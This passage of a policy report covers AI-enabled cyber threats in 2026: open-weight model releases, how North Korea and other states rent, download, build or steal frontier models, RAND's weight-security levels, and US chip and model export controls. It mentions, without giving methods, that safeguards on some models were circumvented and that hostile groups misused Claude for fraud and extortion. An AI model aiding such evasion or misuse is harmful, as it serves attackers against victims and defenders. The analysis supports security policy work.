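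Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A two-week delay would shorten the three months of exposure in the basic case by about a sixth. A three-month delay would eliminate the exposure, but only if every leading open-weight developer agreed to it. The strongest of these developers are Chinese, so an American or British law could not impose a delay on them.

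Delays would also hurt defenders. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer, and can adapt the model to its systems. Low running costs help a small security team as much as they help a criminal. The organisation also can't lose access to the model the way Fable 5's customers did in June. UK AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research.

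Attackers may find it easier to use these advantages, at least for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a company that lets an agent reconfigure its network could shut itself down. The case for a delay is therefore strongest for the few models that add a lot to what attackers can already do, and it holds only if defenders use the extra months.

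### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. At first the change was easier to see in defence than in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

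Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true. The first was about exploitation in general and the second only about attacks that used AI, so some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. Reports from victims also take time to arrive. News coverage of the NCSC's warning gives no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

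The NCSC blamed software frameworks that let AI agents carry out attacks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models, including closed ones. In the quoted passages, the agency does not name any model or say how many attacks used each route.

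The evidence points at least partly to older models, even though the rise in AI-driven attacks began just after GLM-5.3's weights became public. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers were getting good results from easily available models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found no new weaknesses among those being exploited, and no new capabilities in the agents' tools. The changes were in the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks.

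If so, the rise does not show that attackers had begun to use abilities like those of Mythos Preview. The warning period for the simpler abilities behind these attacks had probably ended months earlier, and the attacks increased once software made the models easy for attackers to use. Defenders may therefore get some extra time between the release of an open-weight model and its widespread misuse, but they can't predict how much. A new framework can end that time without any improvement in the models.

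In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) also reconsidered his view of the risk after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Still, he took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were helping to repair the internet.

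The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy and easy to detect, although later frameworks may be stealthier. How attackers get their models still matters for policy, because developers of closed models can look for resellers' accounts and close them. If victims and investigators recorded which model an attacker used and how the attacker got it, governments could tell how much of the rise stricter customer checks might prevent.

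## How North Korea and other hostile states obtain frontier AI

"Rogue state" is a contested policy term for a government seen as hostile, willing to break international rules and hard to deter. It became common in Washington after the Cold War. Lake (1994), then President Clinton's national security adviser, set out the thinking behind it in *Confronting Backlash States*. He argued that five "backlash states" (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) were resisting a worldwide trend towards democracy and free markets, and that the United States should contain these "rogue regimes" and eventually transform them.

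In June 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright replaced the term "rogue state" with "states of concern", as the Clinton administration was easing some sanctions on North Korea. The George W. Bush administration soon brought the old term back. Critics object that it marks a government as an opponent without explaining its conduct. A government that steals money to get round sanctions calls for a different response from one that wants to dominate its neighbours.

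The label also fits Russia badly, because Russia was not on Lake's list and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. But Russia, Iran and North Korea are in the same position in AI, because none of them has a frontier developer. Each can build a model, rent access to one, download open weights, steal a model or get help from a stronger state.

| Route | What the state needs | Where it ends up | Who can obstruct it |
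|---|---|---|---|
| Build | chips, researchers and years of experiments | probably years behind | chip sellers and customs officers |
| Rent | a false identity or an illegal reseller | level with the best public model | the developer |
| Download | chips to run the model | about four months behind in general ability, six to seven in hacking | nobody, once the weights are out |
| Steal | a successful break-in, and chips to run the model | possibly ahead of the best public model | the developer's security team |
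| Get help | a willing partner | no further than the partner's best model | other governments, through pressure on the partner |

### Renting access under false names

Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in North Korea, Iran or Russia, so users there have to disguise who and where they are. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. They used the model to invent careers, write applications and prepare for interviews, then relied on it to do the work. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Work on the visible parts of websites made up 61% of their use, general programming 26%, interview preparation 10% and work on servers 3%.

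North Korea used to train such workers for years at institutions like Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could send. The operatives Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email in English on their own, but they still passed interviews and satisfied their employers, which, according to public reporting, included Fortune 500 companies. Anthropic banned the accounts.

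The FBI estimates that North Korea's remote workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for its weapons programmes. That figure covers the whole scheme, which is older than these models, so it doesn't show how much money AI added. Anthropic judged the operatives' skills only from their conversations with Claude, and competent programmers also give routine work to a model. But the operatives needed help with workplace small talk as well as code, so they probably did depend on Claude.

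Anthropic stopped another North Korean group much earlier. This group sends software developers fake job offers that contain malware. On 22 October 2024 it opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a request. The campaign went on without Claude and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims.

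Iranian and Russian groups have also rented access. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation and simple coding. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among state-backed hackers, while Russian groups used it little. Google suggested the Russians might prefer domestic models or ones they ran themselves.

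A country with strong AI developers of its own may still want to use the leader's model, so catching up wouldn't necessarily end that interest. Anthropic found, for example, that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

Renting access lets a state use the best public model as soon as it goes on sale, however far ahead the leaders are. But the developer can cut off access, so the success of this approach depends on how carefully the leading companies check their customers and whether resellers can get around those checks.

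### What North Korean hackers were doing with AI by late 2026

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported in October that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises Microsoft's four-stage scale of adoption. Three groups were at the top stage, using AI throughout their work. Four were at the third stage, one was at the second, and none was still at the first, experimental stage.

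One of the three most advanced groups, Jade Sleet, posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June. In August and September, another group, Onyx Sleet, produced more than 100 deceptive documents tailored to particular targets, dozens of them within minutes. Onyx Sleet and one other group had also begun using an AI hacking agent. But Microsoft judged that people still directed the operations. The groups' aims hadn't changed, and AI mainly helped them work faster.

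In November, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) covered similar findings from Google. A suspected North Korean group had used AI-assisted deception and abused AI coding assistants to break into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

Some of this evidence is indirect. Microsoft inferred that Onyx Sleet had used AI partly from how fast the documents appeared. Speed can show that a group used a model, but not which model or how the group obtained it.

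### Downloading open weights

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up software for running AI models on its own computers, according to Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026). The software included three widely available programs, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, along with a system for searching documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) reports that the tools could help the group automate attacks, analyse stolen material and write more convincing messages to victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* adds that running models locally let Kimsuky avoid monitoring.

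Kimsuky largely overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, which Microsoft ranked lowest of the eight North Korean groups for AI adoption. Both findings could be right, since a group can install software without using it heavily. But a group that runs open-weight models itself leaves fewer traces for outsiders, so a ranking based on visible activity could underrate it.

Ollama, GPT4All and Msty all run on ordinary personal computers, so their presence doesn't show that Kimsuky can run the largest open-weight models, which need far more hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. At about $40,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $720,000, not counting servers and the extra memory the model needs while running. A state can easily afford this if it can get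 the chips, and a well-funded criminal group might manage it too.

A state can also use an open-weight model without owning any chips. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to a hosted copy of one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group.

Better security at American companies does not stop North Korea from downloading open-weight models. The strongest of these models are Chinese, so what North Korea can download depends mainly on what Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek decide to publish. If these companies stopped publishing models, North Korea could keep the ones it already had but would fall further behind every month.

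### Building a model

North Korea can probably raise the money for a large training run. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed the North Korean group that Microsoft tracks as Jade Sleet. That is more than the nearly $1 billion that Delaney and Acharya estimated for a frontier training run.

Chips and experience are harder to get. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours to train. A thousand similar chips would cost about $40 million at the H100's price and finish that run in 116 days. Experiments would take another two to four times as much compute, so the project would last roughly a year to a year and a half, assuming the researchers made no more mistakes than DeepSeek's did.

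Building its own model makes little sense as a way for North Korea to catch up, because the result would be like one that anyone could download in 2024. It would make more sense for a government that expected open releases to stop or feared hidden flaws in foreign models. Russia is better placed than North Korea to build its own because two Russian companies, Sber and Yandex, already train language models, though neither is near the frontier.

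### Stealing a model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the developer's spending on chips, data and research. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, to use the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Running a model costs far less than training one, and the developer can't monitor the stolen copy.

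RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multi-factor login |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
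| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

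The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. By definition, a system that meets a given level will probably stop most such attacks, although SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

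North Korea is probably among the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million a year, on cyber operations, though the figures date from 2015. North Korean operatives also have experience getting hired under false names, and RAND lists placing a candidate in a company as one way to steal a model. The operatives whom Anthropic caught seemed to want salaries, but the same methods could help get a spy into an AI developer.

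#### How secure the leading developers are

Thiergart, co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, estimated in her talk *Security* (2025) that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind. Delaney and Acharya report that Google said Gemini 2.5 was aligned with SL2.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3 by mid-2026, a security level that is not meant to stop states. Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures, including allowing only approved programs to run. It also limited how fast data could leave its network, but it did so through the network, and SL4 requires the limit to be enforced in hardware. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper from May 2026, judged most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. SL3 is meant to stop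 such criminals, so if that is right, many companies had not reached it. These are outsiders' judgements or companies' own statements, and published inspections would be a better guide.

Access to AI models, or information about them, can leak without anyone stealing weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's models. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if the group had copied the weights.

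Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights quotes Vice President Vance saying that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes. The quote doesn't name a country or a model, so it is weak evidence that any state has stolen frontier weights.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Two years later, it still existed only in drafts and designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version of detailed requirements, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a type of building that could meet them. Thiergart's task force hopes to give American developers the option of SL5 by about mid-2028. She expects developers to resist some measures common in secret government work, such as dividing information so strictly that researchers can't discuss their projects.

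#### What a theft would gain

A stolen model is worth more when the leaders are far ahead of the open-weight developers. A thief who copied Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic's staff received it in February 2026 would have had the capability about eight months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model at roughly the same general level. If open-weight models had been only two months behind, the thief would have gained only that much time for the same risk.

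The advantage from stealing a model also fades, because the thief has one version while the developer keeps building better ones. A government that wants to keep up with the leaders needs to steal repeatedly or learn to train such models itself.

Training methods are another target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. These methods are most useful to a country that has many chips and skilled researchers, such as China. North Korea would gain more from finished weights, which it could use without being able to train a comparable model.

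### Help from a stronger state

Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty in June 2024 that lists artificial intelligence among the fields for scientific cooperation. The treaty is evidence that they intend to cooperate, not that either has transferred models or chips. Russia has no frontier model to share, but it could offer researchers, computing time or a place to work from. Many North Korean IT workers already live in Russia or China.

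China could offer much more, but North Korea doesn't need it to share models secretly while the best Chinese developers publish their weights. Chips or access to a Chinese data centre would help more. Secret sharing of models would become important if Chinese developers stopped publishing, or if the Chinese government had a stronger model that it didn't release. Outsiders would then have trouble detecting the help, because friendly governments can transfer weights without a break-in or a customer account.

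A stronger state also has reasons to refuse to share its AI. It could lose control of a powerful hacking tool, and other governments might hold it responsible for what its partner did. If it did help North Korea or Iran, it would decide how much to share and could stop at any time.

### States, criminals and terrorists

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers can't judge a model's danger without stating who might misuse it. He describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, facilities, money and time. He applies them to an extremist researcher and a small criminal gang. The last column of the table below uses the evidence above to describe North Korea under similar headings. The first row adds each actor's aim.

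| | Extremist researcher | Criminal gang | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | ideological | money | money, intelligence and the regime's survival |
| Skill with AI | low | moderate | varies widely between groups |
| Knowledge | graduate training in microbiology | little about particular targets | experienced hackers and weapons scientists |
| Organisation | works alone | five people, no formal structure | large state bodies |
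| Facilities | shared university laboratory | hacking tools and rented servers | military and nuclear sites |
| Money | under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Time | one to six months | one day to one week | years |

The same model would help the researcher, the gang and North Korea in different ways. The researcher knows the science and mainly needs help with planning. The gang needs information about its targets. North Korea has experts, so it would gain most from running more operations at once and from having workers who can pass as fluent English speakers.

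Criminals have already used AI to make up for a lack of people and skill. Anthropic's 2025 report describes one criminal who used Claude in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, with demands sometimes above $500,000. A British seller offered ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build them without Claude. North Korea's hackers also want money, but unlike these criminals, they have a government to pay them, protect them from arrest and wait years for results.

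Terrorists usually have little money. Zhang cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 and killed almost 3,000 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed just over a dozen. A group's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

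Developers' policies are often vague about attackers. Zhang reviewed 12 policies and found that many used terms like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. One of the more precise policies, from the developer Magic, describes the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Some major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of attackers, although they can't withdraw a model once someone misuses it.

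### Why the number of capable actors matters

Suppose that each capable actor has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that what one does has no effect on the others. With n actors, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Capable actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

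The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why stealing a model and publishing one create different risks. If North Korea steals a model and keeps it secret, only one more actor has it, though that state could gain a dangerous capability months earlier. If a developer publishes an equally capable model, it becomes available to everyone with the hardware and the will to misuse it, which could mean a hundred groups at once.

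The same new model, software flaw or war can make many actors more dangerous together, so their risks are not independent. Suppose a dangerous tool is available in half of all years, and each actor's chance of causing a disaster is 2% in those years and zero in the others. The average is still 1%. With a hundred actors, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 43%, compared with 63% if the actors were independent. But the bad years bring two disasters on average, so defenders would need to prepare for several emergencies at once. Actors also influence one another directly, since a successful attack can inspire imitators or persuade governments to tighten security.

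The assumption of equal intent matters even more. Suppose that five of the hundred actors each have a 1% chance per year, and the other 95, who have the ability but hardly any wish to use it, each have a 0.01% chance. The yearly risk is then 5.8%, compared with 4.9% from the five alone. In this case, counting everyone who can download a model would greatly exaggerate the danger, and a government would learn more by identifying the five.

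### Do intent, skills and materials matter more than AI?

A model can't supply a pathogen, a laboratory or a reason to attack. Zhang draws on research which found that past weapons programmes were often held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and can't fully write down, such as noticing why an experiment has failed. Aum Shinrikyo spent $69 million and got poor results, which supports this view. If it is right, a better model would change little for most groups, because they would still lack hands-on skill and materials.

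The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, but AI could weaken part of it. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only internet search. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This isn't evidence that the model had done so. The possibility matters more for states than for lone extremists because states may already have the laboratories and trained staff that a model can't provide.

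The objection is much weaker for hacking and fraud. Both need few physical materials, and a model can supply much of the skill. North Korea's remote workers did jobs they seemed unqualified for, and the ransomware seller sold programs he apparently couldn't have written alone. Attackers can also find out within minutes whether a program works.

For North Korea, intent is probably the most important limit on catastrophic use of AI. It already has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need AI to threaten mass destruction. Its known uses of AI are mostly attempts to earn or steal money, as one would expect of a heavily sanctioned government that wants to survive. Wanting to survive also gives it reason to avoid an attack that could bring massive retaliation, although the label "rogue state" implies that it is hard to deter. The same motive gives it strong reason to continue fraud and theft, because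 each success pays for the next operation and retaliation has so far been limited.

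## How US controls on chips and models depend on who leads

The US government has more power over American chips and models than over those from China, and it can't recall a Chinese model that North Korea has already downloaded. In 2026 it made three decisions meant to keep American chips and models from rivals, each based on a belief about who leads in AI and why.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

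On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. Anthropic had to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that night that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

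The department published no criteria for the decision. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper, cites reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without safeguards, the models could find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later Anthropic announced, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that the department had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

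The order made sense only if Anthropic's models gave foreigners a hacking ability that they couldn't get elsewhere. Chinese models largely didn't offer it, since GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, was four to seven months behind. But other American models may well have. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, OpenAI made its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive while Anthropic's models were offline, and that model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

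The order was also poorly targeted. American developers already restricted access from China, so most of the people who lost access because of it were Americans and citizens of friendly countries. A flaw in the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and people working for hostile states often hide their nationality.

According to lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. It had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they couldn't download it. The June order showed that the government was willing to depart from that position within a day and without consulting anyone affected.

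### The September advisory on distillation

In early September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), states that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

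The agencies also said the companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The companies also sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and used software that switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. They checked the quality of the answers in case the American developers were deliberately spoiling them.

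The advisory recommends countermeasures but doesn't ban anything. It rests on the belief that American models lead and that Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying them. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

The volume of text is large enough to matter, since about four billion tokens are enough to distil a model like R1. But it doesn't show that distillation was central to anyone's strategy. The advisory says DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, while DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

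In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies agree that it is legitimate and useful. Their complaint is that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and disguised who they were. Distillation being standard doesn't rebut that complaint, though breaking a company's terms is a much smaller offence than stealing its weights.

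### The November rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they weren't allowed to buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, renting was legal because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

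Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) links this opening to the Trump administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. A year later, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China.

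The new rule, in force since 19 November, deals with rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts using them for such customers.

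"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is a small number of chips. Training DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, on 758 of them would take about five months, and the Colossus 1 data centre has about 370 times as many. The rule should therefore affect almost any attempt to train a leading model in a rented data centre. It may have less effect on experiments and serving customers, because a company could spread that work over several data centres and stay under the limit in each. BIS counts data centres together only if they are linked to work as one.

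Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are also exempt. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

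In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing" and in AI. The rule depends on the narrower belief that Chinese developers still need American chips to stay close. Outsiders don't know how much chip capacity these developers rent abroad, so they can't say how much the rule will take away.

The November rule also abolished a control that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. If he is right, the control would not have covered them.

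### The argument for controls

The argument for controls has four premises: the United States leads in AI, the lead depends on chips and access to models, controls preserve the lead, and the extra time in the lead makes the country safer. Someone can accept the first two and still reject the policy.

#### The United States leads

American officials agree that the United States is ahead of China in AI but disagree about how far. In June President Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". The same month his former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the lead at three years or more when chip controls began in October 2022. After the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the lead seemed to Chow to have shrunk to weeks.

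The measurements support Sacks's view better than either extreme. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. K3 looked only weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but that was partly because of when the models were released. The American lead may be longer than these figures suggest, since in November Anthropic had a much stronger model in-house than any it sold.

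#### The lead depends on chips and model access

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute within its borders. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked both the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. A month later, K3 showed that he had overstated this. Having many chips isn't enough to lead, as Meta and xAI have found. But the argument for controls rests only on the claim that Chinese developers would fall further behind with fewer chips.

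The best evidence for that comes from Moonshot. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If each new model is three months behind the leaders when it comes out, and the leaders improve steadily, Moonshot's lag grows by a month every month until its next release.

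| Time between releases | Lag at release | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |

Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would add three months to its average lag, even if every new model came as close to the leaders as before. Ahmed (2026) gives a similar figure for Chinese models in general in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, where he thinks they may fall up to nine months behind. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's if Z.ai or DeepSeek released strong models in between. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the November rule requires licences, and BIS may grant some of them.

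The evidence on model access is weaker. The security agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Nathan Lambert estimates a more modest gain of a few months in particular fields, but even that would matter when the lead is only about five months.

#### Controls preserve the lead

The American lead shrank from years to months while chip controls were in force. Chow attributes this to better algorithms and a Chinese strategy of "fast following". Critics see the shrinking lead as the simplest evidence that controls don't work.

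It isn't a clean test, though, because the controls had gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies could also rent compute abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

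Another objection is that chip scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient, as DeepSeek's savings on memory and computation suggest. At the rates of progress used earlier, halving a follower's compute delays it by about four to six months. Scarcity would cancel that delay only if it made the follower's methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been and the leaders failed to copy them. Scarcity probably does spur efficiency, but the gains seem unlikely to make up for a large loss of compute for long.

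Woodward and Rogoyski compare controls on AI with the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States tried to stop exports of strong encryption. It had largely given up by 2000, because software and published research could cross borders so easily. This is a good reason to expect controls on published weights to fail, but a weaker reason to expect chip controls to fail, because chips are physical and few factories can make them. Controls on access to closed models fall in between, because a developer can cut off any customer it identifies, but the transfer stations exist to hide customers' identities.

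Controls can also push customers towards other suppliers. After the June order, the Japanese company Sakana AI promoted its product, which switches between publicly available models, as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The product relies partly on American models, so it reduces customers' dependence on any one developer more than their dependence on the United States.

#### The time gained improves security

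If overseas chips help Chinese companies build powerful open-weight models, restricting those chips could give defenders longer to prepare. In the earlier example, delaying every leading open-weight developer by three months gave defenders enough time to finish their repairs. Axios reports that officials and lawmakers also fear that China will use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions, and a delay would postpone those uses too.

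The delay is worth little if defenders don't use it, and some controls make it harder for them to do so. The June order took Anthropic's best models away from network defenders, while attackers kept every open-weight model they had already downloaded. One security researcher told Axios that he used frontier models to see which abilities attackers would have next, and worried that restricting them would give defenders less warning. Chip controls don't create this problem for defenders in the United States or most allied countries, so the premise that defenders benefit from the delay is stronger for the November rule than for the June order.

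The cyberattacks seen so far don't depend much on frontier models. They mostly exploit old software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country with little money would gain more protection today from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model.

### How a small lag supports opposite policies

People use a lag of a few months to argue for both tighter and looser controls. Those who want tighter controls conclude that the lead is at risk, so the government should close every loophole. The Republican congressman Michael Lawler told Congress that renting chips gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the rules, and the House has passed his bill to extend the controls to rentals. Those who want looser controls conclude that four years of restrictions have failed, cost American companies sales, and given their customers a reason to leave.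 Axios took this side in June, writing that every move to protect the lead "only hands rivals another reason to route around it".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has cited American leadership in AI both to loosen controls and to tighten them. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200, saying it would consider sales case by case. It justified the change by the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and secure the benefits of leading in AI. In November it cited American leadership again to restrict renting such chips.

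The two sides disagree about what the lag would have been without controls. If the lag is five months and would otherwise have been two, controls added three months, and tightening them might add more. If it would have been five months anyway, controls added nothing. Benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because they measure only the actual lag.

Other evidence could help to separate the two views.

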